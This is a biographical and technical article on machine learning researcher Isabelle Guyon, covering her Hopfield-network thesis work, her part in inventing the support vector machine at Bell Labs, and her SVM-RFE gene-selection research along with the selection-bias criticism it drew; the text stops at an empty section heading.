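# Isabelle Guyon: a professional biography, from Bell Labs to Paris-Saclay and Google DeepMind

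## Who is Isabelle Guyon, and how did she come to machine learning?

Isabelle Guyon, born in Paris in 1961, is a researcher in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. She is best known for co-inventing the support vector machine (SVM), a method for sorting data into categories. She devised it in 1991 at AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey with Bernhard Boser, later her husband, and the Russian mathematician Vladimir Vapnik. She has since worked on cancer data, founded ChaLearn, a non-profit that runs machine learning competitions, and held a chair at Université Paris-Saclay. In 2020 she shared a Frontiers of Knowledge Award with Vapnik and the German researcher Bernhard Schölkopf for "fundamental contributions to machine learning", as the committee put it in the BBVA Foundation's *Isabelle Guyon*.

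| Date | Post or qualification |
|---|---|
| 1985 | Engineering degree, ESPCI, Paris |
| 1988 | Doctorate, Université Pierre-et-Marie-Curie, Paris |
| 1989–1996 | AT&T Bell Laboratories: postdoctoral researcher, then permanent staff |
| 1996 | Independent consultant in Berkeley, California, under the name Clopinet |
| 2011 | Founder of ChaLearn |
| 2015 | Professor, Université Paris-Saclay |
| October 2022 | Google; now a director and research scientist at Google DeepMind |

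### Disputed dates

Guyon and the BBVA Foundation both say she spent seven years at Bell Labs, but an interviewer for her engineering school's alumni newsletter says six. That interview appeared in the same issue as 10rueV@uquelin's *Gérard Dreyfus (86) : l’apprentissage, c’est pas sorcier !* (2004), a conversation with her thesis adviser. Seven years fits better with a start in 1989 and with 1996, the year her consulting practice began according to MLconf's *Isabelle Guyon*, a conference biography. She had also been a student intern at Bell Labs before 1989, and the computer science bibliography dblp lists a 1988 paper she wrote with Lawrence Jackel's group there.

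The move to California looks like a contradiction at first. Guyon, in *Data Mining History*, places the invention of the SVM in the last three months before she and Boser moved to Berkeley, so in 1991 or 1992, while the usual date for her leaving Bell Labs is 1996. Both can be right. When Boser took a professorship at Berkeley she went with him and kept her job on the other coast, working remotely and visiting her group about one week in five. That lasted three years, she told 10rueV@uquelin, and she left under a voluntary departure scheme when AT&T split itself up. (Three years from 1992 makes 1995, so somebody has probably rounded something.)

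Université Paris-Saclay's *Algorithms that learn and classify* (2020) dates Guyon's arrival there to 2016, but she gives 2015, and the table uses her date.

### A chemist among the physicists

ESPCI, the École supérieure de physique et de chimie industrielles de la Ville de Paris, trains engineers in both physics and chemistry. Guyon, a chemist, became the first doctoral student in Gérard Dreyfus's electronics laboratory, where Dreyfus and his colleague Léon Personnaz supervised her thesis. She co-wrote the laboratory's first theoretical paper on neural networks in 1985, the year she graduated.

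Neural networks were an unusual subject to choose. Dreyfus had turned his new laboratory towards them in 1982, and he recalled in 10rueV@uquelin that a mathematician in the Academy of Sciences dismissed the whole field as "brandouillage de connexions", roughly "fiddling with connections". Other researchers of his generation with similar ideas struggled to get them accepted at the national research bodies. Dreyfus had an easier time because the physicist Pierre-Gilles de Gennes, who ran ESPCI, tolerated the project at first and backed it firmly once results appeared in good physics journals.

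The kind of neural network that physicists studied in those years came from John Hopfield, an American physicist, who described it in 1982. It has N units, called neurons, each in one of two states, +1 or −1. A number Jᵢⱼ, the coupling, sets how strongly neuron j acts on neuron i. At each step a neuron adds up the states of the others, weighted by the couplings, and takes the sign of the sum:

Sᵢ(t+1) = sign( Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ Sⱼ(t) )

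Such a network can work as a memory. Suppose each neuron stands for one pixel of a black-and-white picture. With the right couplings, a stored picture is a fixed point, meaning the rule leaves it unchanged. If the network starts from a copy that is not too damaged, the rule restores the original. Physicists call the set of starting points that lead back to a picture its basin of attraction.

Physicists recognised the equations because they are nearly the same as those for a spin glass, with neurons in place of spins. A spin glass is a magnetic material in which each atom's spin points up or down, and some pairs of atoms favour pointing the same way and others opposite ways, in no regular order. If the couplings are symmetric (Jᵢⱼ = Jⱼᵢ) and the neurons update one at a time, the updates lower the network's energy, −½ Σ Jᵢⱼ Sᵢ Sⱼ, and a stored picture is a local minimum of that energy. Statistical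 physics had tools for studying such systems. Dreyfus credits it with much of the real progress of the 1980s, and he thought the brain was useless as a guide beyond the first inspiration.

The hard part was choosing the couplings. Hopfield used Hebb's rule, which adds one term per stored pattern: Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢ ξⱼ, where ξᵢ is the state of neuron i in a pattern and the sum runs over the patterns. When the network is given a stored pattern, each neuron receives the correct signal plus a disturbance from every other pattern, in proportion to how much the two patterns overlap. Random patterns hardly overlap, so the network can hold about 0.14N of them if a few wrong bits are acceptable. The rule does badly on letters of the alphabet because they overlap a great deal.

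In *Information storage and retrieval in spin-glass like neural networks*, Personnaz, Guyon and Dreyfus (1985) replaced the adding-up with a system of linear equations. They showed that, for most sets of patterns, solving these equations gives couplings that make every pattern stable. The equations require each pattern to produce a signal of exactly the same strength at each neuron. The method works for overlapping patterns as long as none is a linear combination of the others, so a network of N neurons can store at most N patterns this way.

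Guyon, Personnaz and colleagues next let a neuron respond to products of several other neurons' states as well as to single states. In *High Order Neural Networks for Efficient Associative Memory Design*, they reported that such networks stored and retrieved both single patterns and sequences perfectly. A related 1988 article in *Physical Review A* described a network that stored poems by Verlaine and could recover a sequence from a fragment, even one containing mistakes.

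Computing all the products takes a lot of work, though, because a network of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs and far more triples. Guyon's thesis work avoided this with a known technique, later named the kernel trick. The calculation needs only a measure of how similar two patterns are when their products are included. A kernel, which is a function of the two original patterns, gives that number directly, without listing the products. She and her advisers applied the trick to Hopfield's networks. She defended her thesis, on neural networks for pattern recognition, in 1988.

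### What a program learns from 600 digits

According to Dreyfus, the first significant application of this work was reading handwritten postcodes. A mail-sorting machine has to recognise a 7 in new handwriting, which is a different task from recovering a stored picture.

A data set that Guyon used in those years illustrates the field's standard vocabulary. It consists of 1,200 images of handwritten digits, each 16 by 16 black or white pixels and labelled with the digit it represents. Supervised learning means fitting a program to labelled examples so that it can label new cases. A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of several categories. A very simple classifier for recognizing a 3 multiplies the value of each of the 256 pixels by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the image as a 3 if the total is above zero. Training means adjusting the weights until the classifier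 labels the examples correctly.

Researchers train on only some of the images, here 600, and keep the other 600 as test data. Generalisation is how well a learned rule works on cases it was not fitted to, so it cannot be measured on the training images. With hundreds of weights and only 600 examples, a classifier can learn accidental details, such as a stray dark pixel that appears in several of the training 3s. This is called overfitting, and it makes the classifier score well in training but badly on the test.

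A few years later at Bell Labs, Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues measured the effect on these images and reported it in *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*. A plain linear classifier got 12.7% of the test cases wrong. They then added a penalty on large weights, which limits how closely the classifier can fit accidental patterns in the training images. It made more mistakes on those images than before, but its test error fell to 6.3%. The number of weights was a poor guide to the danger of overfitting. When the researchers gave the classifier products of pixel pairs, it had 66,049 weights to fit on 600 examples, yet with the penalty its test error fell again, to 1.5%.

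These test figures may be slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the penalty strength that gave the lowest test error. They noted that a reliable estimate would in principle need a further set of images. A theoretical bound computed without the test images pointed to the same setting.

### The Paris comparison and minover

The digits came from a study in which Guyon, Dreyfus and Personnaz had compared methods. The published version, from 1989, also lists John Denker and Yann LeCun of Bell Labs as authors. By her account, Guyon was testing neural networks against kernel methods. A neural network reduces its training examples to a set of couplings, while a kernel method keeps the examples and compares each new image with them.

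Guyon names three kinds. Parzen windows place a small bump of probability around every training example and choose the category whose bumps have the largest total at the new image. In the method of potential functions, which Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer developed in Moscow in the 1960s, each example acts a little like an electric charge, and the classifier adds up the examples' influence at the new point. Least-squares kernel regression, which she associates with Tomaso Poggio's work, also computes a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, choosing the weights to fit the training labels as closely as possible.

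Around the same time, she noticed an algorithm by Krauth and Mézard, two physicists working nearby at the École Normale Supérieure. In *Learning algorithms with optimal stability in neural networks* (1987), they were concerned with basins of attraction, because storing a picture as a fixed point is not much use if one wrong pixel sends the network elsewhere. Measuring a basin directly takes enormous computation, so they settled for what they called a "poor man's version" of the problem.

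A neuron's incoming couplings form a vector J. For each stored pattern the neuron has a correct answer, +1 or −1, and η is the pattern multiplied by that answer. The neuron answers correctly whenever J·η is positive. Krauth and Mézard wanted J·η to be well above zero for every pattern, so they fixed the length of J at 1 and made the smallest J·η as large as possible. They called this value the stability, Δ. Flipping a few pixels can shift the neuron's sum by only a limited amount, so a large Δ guarantees that the neuron still gives the correct answer.

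Their algorithm, minover (for "minimum overlap"), is short:

1. Start with J = 0.
2. Find the pattern with the smallest J·η, the one the neuron handles worst.
3. If that value is no greater than a chosen number c, add η/N to J and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, rescale J to length 1 and stop.

If a solution exists, the procedure stops after at most (2c+1)N/Δ² steps, where Δ is the best possible stability. The stability it reaches approaches Δ as c grows. Minover always corrects the worst pattern, while older rules of this type correct the patterns one after another.

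Krauth and Mézard also gave a geometrical picture that shows how Guyon's rule compares with others. The vectors η all have the same length, like arrows from the centre of a sphere to its surface, and the best J is the axis of the narrowest cone that holds them all. Hebb's rule takes their average direction. The 1985 rule of Personnaz, Guyon and Dreyfus finds a cone with every pattern on its surface, which works well for a small number of unrelated patterns but is not the narrowest cone. In the narrowest cone, only the difficult patterns lie on the surface, and they alone fix the axis. With couplings chosen this way, a large network can store up to 2N random patterns, compared with at most N for the 1985 rule.

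It was less clear how much this improved a network's memory. Krauth and Mézard assumed that a larger Δ brings larger basins of attraction, and left that to be tested in later simulations. With 80 neurons and 40 random patterns, minover typically guaranteed that a network could correct just 1.7 wrong bits in a single step.

The idea matters more for classification. If the patterns are training examples and the neuron's correct answers are their labels, Δ is the margin, the distance between a classifier's boundary and the nearest training examples. Vapnik had worked on the same quantity in Moscow in the 1960s.

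Guyon remembers both the comparison and minover as dating from 1989. But Krauth and Mézard published minover in 1987 and she defended her thesis in 1988, so only the comparison's appearance in print dates from 1989. By then she had a kernel trick that worked on Hopfield networks and knew that minover maximised the margin. She told 10rueV@uquelin that she was hurrying to finish the thesis and neglected to try minover, let alone apply the kernel trick to it. She left for Bell Labs on what she thought was a one-year postdoc, after which she hoped for a career in basic research at the CNRS, France's national research organisation. Her colleagues at Bell Labs pressed her to join their work on neural networks, and she put kernel methods aside.

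## What did she contribute to the support vector machine at Bell Labs?

### Larry Jackel's group

At Bell Labs, Guyon joined Larry Jackel's Adaptive Systems Research group, which also included Yann LeCun, Léon Bottou, Yoshua Bengio, John Denker, Patrice Simard, Sara Solla and Corinna Cortes. Cortes had come to neural networks through spin glasses, much as the Paris physicists had. She told the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2023) that she arrived for a summer internship and ended up spending most of her graduate years at Bell Labs.

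Much of their work concerned handwriting. LeCun and others trained networks to read postcodes, and in 1990 Guyon built one that recognised characters written on a touch screen. Guyon recalled in *Acceptance speech* (2021) that people then expected the pen to replace the keyboard. Typing stayed faster, and pen computers never replaced those with keyboards.

Nearly everyone in the group used multi-layer perceptrons, neural networks that pass a signal through successive layers of neurons. Boser was building special hardware for them. Guyon first used what she had learned from minover to develop a method for enlarging these networks' margins. Vapnik, who shared her office, was pushing another algorithm for maximising the margin, and the two had heated discussions about it.

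Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had started work on Vapnik's algorithm, the "generalised portrait" method, in Moscow in 1962 and first published its ideas in 1964, as Chervonenkis recounted in *Early History of Support Vector Machines* (2013).

### Three months before Berkeley

By Guyon's account, the invention began when Boser decided to implement Vapnik's algorithm in the three months before the couple left for California. The algorithm had some success but could only draw straight boundaries. Vapnik suggested adding products of features, such as products of pixel pairs, to its inputs. Guyon proposed using a kernel instead, as Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer had in their method of potential functions. She had already used the trick on Hopfield networks.

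Vapnik resisted because those three had belonged to a competing team at his old institute. The rivalry is plausible because, according to the Institute of Control Sciences' *Vladimir N. Vapnik*, the three were among the few people studying pattern recognition when Vapnik and Chervonenkis joined a different laboratory there. Boser tried the kernel anyway, and it worked.

### How the method works

Each training example is a vector xᵢ, for instance the 256 pixel values of a digit, with a label yᵢ of +1 or −1. A linear classifier answers with the sign of w·x + b, where w holds the weights and b is a constant. Its boundary is the set of points where

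w·x + b = 0

An example lies at a distance |w·x + b| / ‖w‖ from this boundary, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Doubling both w and b leaves the boundary in place, so one can choose the scale on which the nearest examples give exactly +1 or −1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, and the widest margin belongs to the shortest w. Training therefore means solving this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example

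The constraints keep every example on the correct side of the boundary and at least the margin away from it. The problem has a single minimum, whereas a multi-layer network can end up with different weights depending on where its training starts.

The next step replaces the weights with one unknown per example. Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, does this with Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for optimisation under constraints. Each constraint gets a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0, and the multipliers enter a combined function:

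L = ½‖w‖² − Σ αᵢ [yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − 1]

At the solution, the derivatives of L with respect to w and b are zero. That gives w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. Putting both back into L produces what mathematicians call the dual problem:

maximise Σ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ) subject to αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0

The examples now appear only in dot products. The same goes for the finished classifier, which takes the sign of Σ αᵢyᵢ(xᵢ·x) + b.

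Most terms in that sum usually vanish. At the solution, αᵢ multiplied by its bracket in L must equal zero for every example. If an example lies beyond the margin, its bracket is positive, so its αᵢ must be zero. Only examples exactly at the margin can have a positive αᵢ, and those that do are the support vectors. Deleting all the other examples and training again would give the same boundary. Burges compares the boundary to a stiff sheet on which each support vector pushes with a force αᵢ, so that the forces balance.

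A curved boundary requires one more change. Suppose φ(x) is a longer vector that contains the original features and their products. A flat boundary among the φ(x) can be a curved one among the original examples. Since the dual problem uses the examples only in dot products, the kernel K(x,x') = φ(x)·φ(x') can replace xᵢ·xⱼ everywhere, with no other change to the algorithm.

A kernel can greatly reduce the computation. With K = (1 + x·x')⁴, comparing two digit images takes 256 multiplications, a sum and a fourth power. In *Automatic Capacity Tuning of Very Large VC-dimension Classifiers*, a companion to their main paper, Guyon, Boser and Vapnik put the number of entries in the corresponding φ(x) at about four billion. Another popular kernel, exp(−‖x−x'‖²/2σ²), corresponds to a φ(x) with infinitely many entries. A function can serve as K only if it equals a dot product in some space, and Burges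 gives the mathematical test for this, Mercer's condition.

### Four points that no line can separate

The "exclusive or" (XOR) problem is a small example that shows the whole calculation. It has four points, (1,1), (−1,−1), (1,−1) and (−1,1). Points whose coordinates have the same sign get the label −1, and the other two get +1.

No straight line can separate the two classes. The value of w·x + b would have to be positive at (1,−1) and (−1,1), and those two values add up to 2b, so b would have to be positive. The values at (1,1) and (−1,−1) would have to be negative, but they also add up to 2b, so b would have to be negative too.

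Now use the kernel K = (1 + x·x')². Each point compared with itself gives (1+2)² = 9. Opposite corners give (1−2)² = 1, and adjacent corners, whose dot product is 0, also give 1. The four points play symmetrical roles, so their multipliers are all equal to some α. The function to maximise is then

4α − ½(36 + 4 − 8)α² = 4α − 16α²

Here 36 comes from the four points compared with themselves, 4 from pairs with the same label and −8 from pairs with different labels, counting each pair in both orders. The maximum is at α = 1/8, so every point is a support vector. The constant b comes out as zero, and the decision function is

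⅛[(1+x₁−x₂)² + (1−x₁+x₂)² − (1+x₁+x₂)² − (1−x₁−x₂)²] = −x₁x₂

This gives −1 at the two points with equal signs and +1 at the other two. The product x₁x₂ is the one feature that solves the problem, and the algorithm found it without anyone computing a list of products.

### The 1992 digit tests

Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, tried the method on two sets of handwritten digits. One was the 1,200 clean images from the Paris comparison. The other came from real mail and had 7,300 training images and 2,000 test images. They trained ten classifiers on each set, each to tell one digit from the other nine. On a set with several thousand examples, each classifier took less than five minutes of computing time.

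The mail images were much harder to classify. A linear classifier trained in the usual way, by minimising the average squared error, got more than 25% of the test images wrong. The linear maximum-margin classifier got 15.2% wrong. Some of these errors arose because a single mislabelled or meaningless image near the boundary can move the boundary a long way. But such an image also tends to have a large αᵢ, so a person can use these values to find the examples worth checking. After the researchers removed bad images from the training set, the error fell to 10.5%.

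Kernels lowered the error rate further, to 5.8% with products of two pixels and 4.9% with products of up to four. A five-layer neural network that LeCun's team had designed for digits got 5.1% on the same data. The two were effectively tied, since the difference was about four images out of 2,000 and 4.9% was the best test-set result among five polynomial orders. But the kernel classifier did this without the built-in knowledge about images that the network had.

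The classifier had billions of possible weights but, surprisingly, did not badly overfit 7,300 images. Boser and colleagues explained this by imagining removing one training example, retraining the classifier and testing it on that example. If the example was not a support vector, the boundary does not move and the classifier still labels the example correctly. With m support vectors among p examples, the error rate of this procedure is therefore at most m/p, however many weights there are. In these tests, m was far smaller than p.

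### What the soft margin added

The 1992 method looks for a boundary that gets every training example right, and if none exists it has no solution. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, removed this restriction by letting each example fall short of the margin by an amount ξᵢ, at a price. In its most common form, the problem becomes:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

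A large C makes errors expensive, and a small C accepts more of them in exchange for a wider margin. In the dual problem the only change is that no αᵢ may exceed C, which limits how hard one bad example can push on the boundary. (In their own experiments, Cortes and Vapnik penalised the square of the total instead.)

They tested it on a postal set of the same size as the 1992 one:

| Order of polynomial | Test error, Boser and colleagues | Test error, Cortes and Vapnik |
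|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 4.3% |

The soft margin does not explain all of the improvement, since Cortes and Vapnik also centred, straightened and smoothed the images first. The linear result got worse, probably because the 1992 team had cleaned its training data by hand. People reading the same kind of digits had an error rate of 2.5%.

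On a larger set, with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images and no such preparation, a fourth-order classifier had an error rate of 1.1%. In the benchmark study that included this test, Guyon and her co-authors remarked that the classifier would have done just as well if the pixels had been scrambled in the same way in every image.

### A network that compares signatures

A person chooses a kernel, which sets the measure of similarity, before training. Guyon also worked on a neural network that learns its own measure. In *Signature Verification using a "Siamese" Time Delay Neural Network*, Bromley, Guyon and colleagues (1994) wanted to check signatures at a shop counter against a model that would fit in the 80 bytes available on a credit card's magnetic strip.

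The customer signs on a tablet that records the pen's position 200 times a second, even when the pen is just above the surface. A forger who has seen only the finished signature does not know its rhythm. The system converts each signature to 200 points in time, with eight measurements at each point, such as the pen's speed and direction.

Two copies of a network, with identical weights, each turn one signature into a list of numbers called a feature vector. A final unit computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Training adjusts the shared weights so that two genuine signatures by one person give a cosine near 1, while a genuine signature and a forgery give one near −1. In use, the system needs only one copy, and it compares the new signature's vector with a model built from six earlier signatures.

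Volunteers at a university and in company cafeterias supplied the signatures and tried to forge other people's. The researchers threw out some false names, such as Mickey Mouse. They trained the network on up to 7,701 pairs, drawn from 982 genuine signatures and 402 forgeries, and tested it on another 532 genuine signatures and 424 forgeries.

At a setting that caught 80% of the forgeries, the best network accepted 95.5% of the genuine signatures. Those rates depend heavily on the forgers, some of whom practised while others hardly tried. The team had designed a different network for the card, with shorter feature vectors and a model that fit into 80 bytes. Bell Labs showed a demonstration system to customers, and the researchers hoped for a field trial.

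### Who should get the credit?

The BBVA Foundation credits Vapnik and Guyon with the SVM and Schölkopf with extending it through kernel methods. This is misleading, because the 1992 paper already used kernels. Schölkopf joined the work in 1994, as one of Vapnik's doctoral students, and greatly widened the range of problems that kernels could handle. The foundation's summary also leaves out Boser, the first author of the 1992 paper, but Guyon credited him in her speech with implementing the first SVM.

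Guyon claims credit for combining two existing methods. She described SVMs to Université Paris-Saclay as "the culmination of several ideas", namely Vapnik's wide-margin algorithm and the kernel methods she had studied for her doctorate. The 1992 paper cites earlier work on both. Combining them was an advance because a maximum-margin classifier without kernels can draw only straight boundaries, and the older kernel methods lacked the margin's protection against overfitting.

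In his paper with Cortes, Vapnik divides the history into a conceptual problem, which boundary to choose, and a technical one, how to compute it in a space with billions of dimensions. They write that Vapnik's work had solved the first by 1965, and that Boser, Guyon and Vapnik solved the second in 1992. This is consistent with Guyon's account, but they don't say which of the three proposed the kernel. Neither Vapnik nor Boser seems to have published an account of those three months.

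Guyon's version therefore rests on her memory, in a Facebook post she wrote decades later. But there are good reasons to believe it, since she had used the kernel trick in her thesis and she credits Boser and Vapnik with important roles.

Other accounts divide the credit differently. Cortes told ACM that she developed SVMs with Vapnik, and ACM gave them both its Paris Kanellakis Award for their work on the theory. In *Support Vector Machine (and Statistical Learning Theory) Tutorial*, Weston credits Boser, Guyon and Vapnik, who wrote the 1992 paper, with introducing the method. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an SVM. The 1992 paper has the margin, the kernel and the "supporting patterns", but Cortes and Vapnik added the soft margin and introduced the name "support-vector network".

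The BBVA Foundation's prize belongs to the twelfth edition of the Frontiers of Knowledge Awards, which is dated 2019. The winners were announced in 2020, the year Guyon uses for the prize, and she gave her acceptance speech on 21 September 2021.

### SVMs and neural networks since

SVMs spread quickly in the second half of the 1990s. Hearst's *Support vector machines* introduced them to readers of a computing magazine in 1998 as an "interesting new racehorse in the Machine Learning stable". By then researchers had used them to find faces in photographs, identify speakers and sort texts by topic. Burges reported that they matched or clearly beat competing methods in most comparisons. He also called them "abysmally slow" at classifying new cases, because each one has to be compared with every support vector.

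Neural networks became popular again once computers were fast enough and training sets large enough, and today's large language models are neural networks. Cortes still thinks SVMs have a theoretical advantage, because they have a single best solution and mathematical guarantees about generalisation, while deep learning has neither. Burges was more cautious in 1998, writing that no theory yet guaranteed that SVMs would generalise well.

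In an interview about her BBVA Foundation award, Guyon said that SVMs had replaced neural networks, her "first love", in her own work, though she had not intended it. She regards the two as complementary. For example, a program may need to recognise children's faces from only a few pictures. A neural network can learn from a large collection of other images how to break an image down into useful parts, and an SVM can then learn the faces from the few examples. She compared this to human memory, in which people learn from long experience what to look for and keep a few examples in short-term memory to compare with. SVMs also suit data with thousands of measurements on only a few cases, such as the gene data she worked on next.

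## What did she do between Bell Labs and Paris-Saclay?

### Clopinet and Biowulf

From 1996 Guyon worked for herself in Berkeley under the name Clopinet. She consulted in biotechnology and computer vision, according to Benefunder's profile of her, *Initiating a collaborative effort to answer diverse needs in data science*. After years of work on handwriting, she began to look for patterns in tissue, blood and urine samples.

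Her best-known cancer research came out of her work with Stephen Barnhill, a doctor who headed a start-up called Biowulf. Guyon recalled that she, Vapnik and Schölkopf helped assemble its researchers, who included Jason Weston, André Elisseeff, Olivier Chapelle, Olivier Bousquet, Nello Cristianini, Peter Bartlett and Asa Ben Hur. She gave no dates for the company, but on a paper submitted in March 2000 her address is Barnhill Bioinformatics in Savannah, Georgia, probably the same venture under another name. By 2003 she was publishing under the Clopinet name again.

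### More genes than patients

A DNA microarray measures how active thousands of genes are in one tissue sample. In the late 1990s, several laboratories put microarray datasets online, each covering only a few dozen patients. With so many more measurements than patients, even a linear classifier easily overfits.

The SVM's wide margin gives some protection against this, but not enough. Using fewer genes also had practical advantages, since a diagnostic test that measures five is cheaper than one that measures 7,000, and biologists can check five genes one by one. Choosing the few input variables that a prediction needs is called feature selection.

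The usual method at the time scored each gene separately. Golub and colleagues, who published a well-known set of leukaemia data in 1999, took the difference between a gene's average activity in two groups of patients and divided it by the sum of the gene's standard deviations in those groups. A high score means the gene separates the groups well by itself. But the top 20 genes may all carry the same information, and the method misses genes that are useful only in combination.

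### How SVM-RFE chooses genes

Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002), in *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines*, used the classifier itself to choose the genes. They called the method recursive feature elimination, or SVM-RFE. It first puts all genes on the same scale, by subtracting each gene's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and then repeats four steps:

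1. Train a linear SVM on the genes that remain.
2. Square the weight wᵢ that the SVM gives to each gene.
3. Remove the gene with the smallest square.
4. Return to step 1 until no genes are left.

Reversing the order of removal ranks the genes, with the last one remaining at the top. The squared weight is a sensible criterion because a linear SVM minimises ½‖w‖², and setting one weight to zero changes that quantity by ½wᵢ². Removing the gene with the smallest squared weight therefore changes the solution least.

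Retraining after each removal takes time, but ranking the genes once and keeping the top few can lose a useful signal entirely. Suppose two genes are copies of signal A and three are copies of an equally useful signal B. If the classifier gives each signal a weight of 1/2, split equally among its copies, the A genes get 1/4 each and the B genes 1/6 each, so the top two genes are both copies of A. SVM-RFE removes a B gene first and retrains, which raises the two remaining B genes to 1/4 each, the same as the A genes. If it removes another B gene next, the last one gets the full 1/2, so an A gene is removed after that, leaving one copy of each signal.

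On a Pentium processor, the ranking took about 15 minutes for 2,000 genes and three hours for 7,129. Removing many genes at once in the early rounds saves time.

### Leukaemia and colon cancer

The leukaemia data covered 72 patients and 7,129 genes, and the task was to tell two types of the disease apart. Guyon and her co-authors chose genes and trained classifiers on 38 patients, then tested them on the other 34. An SVM using all the genes got five patients wrong. It got none wrong with 8 or 16 genes chosen by SVM-RFE, while the best result with Golub's ranking was one error, using 64 genes. Golub's simpler classifier did just as well as the SVM with genes from SVM-RFE, so the choice of genes mattered more than the choice of classifier. But one error against none is thin evidence, and the researchers calculated only 84% confidence that the SVM-RFE genes were better.

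The colon data consisted of 62 tissue samples, 40 from tumours and 22 normal, with measurements for 2,000 genes. Tumours are rich in epithelial cells and normal colon tissue has a lot of muscle, so a classifier can do well by detecting muscle instead of cancer. When the researchers trained on half the samples and tested on the other half, SVM-RFE made three errors out of 31 and Golub's method made six, but both ranked a muscle gene first.

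They suspected that 31 training samples were too few, so they used all 62 to choose the genes. They measured the error with the leave-one-out test from the 1992 SVM paper, which retrains the classifier without one example and then tests it on that example. SVM-RFE now reached 100% accuracy with seven genes, while Golub's method reached 90% at best. With four genes, the figures were 98% and 86%. The highest muscle gene had dropped to 41st place in the SVM's ranking but was fifth in Golub's. Guyon and her colleagues thought the support vectors explained this. An SVM depends on these borderline cases, which here included tumours with a lot of muscle and normal samples with little, while Golub's method compares averages.

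They also searched the medical literature for the seven top colon genes and found a plausible link to cancer for every one. They did not check these links in the laboratory, and a long enough search would probably turn up a plausible link for most genes. One of the seven belonged to *Trypanosoma brucei*, a parasite. They suspected a mistake until they found a report that *Trypanosoma* infection protects people against colon cancer, and then suggested a possible vaccine. But the title of the thesis they cite describes an experiment on rats with another species, *T. cruzi*.

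### The selection-bias criticism

A more serious problem with the perfect leave-one-out scores was that the left-out sample had already helped to choose the genes, as Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) pointed out in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*. Among thousands of genes, some will match the labels of 62 samples by chance, and a selection method will tend to pick them. Leaving a sample out afterwards does not correct for this, so a valid test has to repeat the whole selection each time without the samples it holds back.

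They ran SVM-RFE on random halves of the colon data, tested it on the other halves and averaged the results over 50 such splits. The test error never fell below 17.5%, however many genes they kept. When they used all the samples, they estimated that the leave-one-out error was too low by 10 to 15 percentage points for colon cancer and by 2 to 3 for leukaemia.

Their most convincing experiment used colon data with randomly shuffled labels, so there was nothing to learn. SVM-RFE still had a leave-one-out error close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. When they repeated the selection properly, the error was between 40% and 45%, as expected from guessing.

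The 2002 paper had warning signs too. On the colon data, the method made three errors on 31 held-out samples but none on 62 under leave-one-out. In another experiment, Guyon and her co-authors tried many combinations of leukaemia genes and found a pair that made no leave-one-out errors but misclassified 13 of the 34 test patients. They wrote that leave-one-out error was "of little use" by itself for deciding how many genes to keep, because so many sets of genes scored zero.

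The criticism does not invalidate the method. The researchers chose the genes without using data from the 34 leukaemia test patients, so that result does not have this bias, although they used the test results to pick the best number of genes. Ambroise and McLachlan also confirmed that one can discard all but about 64 genes without losing accuracy. But they found little evidence that discarding genes improves accuracy, which was a large part of the original claim.

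Guyon does not seem to have published a direct reply. Her 2003 review with Elisseeff comes closest, recommending that an independent test set be set aside for the final evaluation. A footnote adds that, when data are very scarce, leave-one-out can serve as an "outer loop" around the selection process, which is the critics' remedy. This remedy has become common practice among users of SVM-RFE. For example, *Screening of hub inflammatory bowel disease biomarkers and identification of immune-related functions* (2023) describes putting the entire selection inside such a loop.

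### A variable that is useless alone

*An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) introduced a special issue of a journal and became one of Guyon's most cited papers. The review sorts selection methods into three families. Filters choose variables before training, usually by scoring each one separately. Wrappers test subsets of variables on a classifier and keep those that predict best. Embedded methods, such as SVM-RFE, select variables as part of training.

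Guyon and Elisseeff mainly argue that a variable's usefulness depends on which others are available. In one of their examples, a variable has exactly the same distribution in both classes and still improves the classification. As an invented illustration, suppose gene A's measured level is 5 + q in healthy patients and 6 + q in sick ones, where q depends on how the laboratory handled the sample and ranges from −3 to 3. Gene A alone is a poor guide because q varies by more than the difference between the groups. Gene B's level is q in every patient, so it is useless by itself. But A − B is always 5 for healthy patients and 6 for sick ones. A filter that scores genes one at a time would discard B. In the XOR problem, the two variables together determine the class, though neither is useful alone.

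The review, however, recommends trying the simplest things first, the only advice in its ten-point checklist that Guyon and Elisseeff consider almost certainly valid. Methods that consider variables together can overfit more easily, and Guyon and Elisseeff admit that these methods' advantage over simple ranking is "not always significant". They advise starting with a linear classifier and comparing a simple ranking with a method that adds or removes variables step by step.

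### Why treatment needs causes

A good predictor can be useless as a target for treatment. A protein that a tumour releases into the blood may be an excellent sign of cancer, but a drug that removes the protein does not remove the tumour. Guyon said that realising this led her to spend many years on causal discovery, which means working out from data which variables affect which others. The review had already noted that observational data show only correlations, and that it takes "a leap of faith" to decide that one gene activated another and so caused a symptom.

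Feature selection can hinder the search for causes. It discards redundant variables, and a cause may look redundant if one of its effects predicts the disease equally well. In 2007 Guyon, Constantin Aliferis and Elisseeff wrote a technical report for Clopinet called *Causal Feature Selection*.

### The 2003 feature selection challenge

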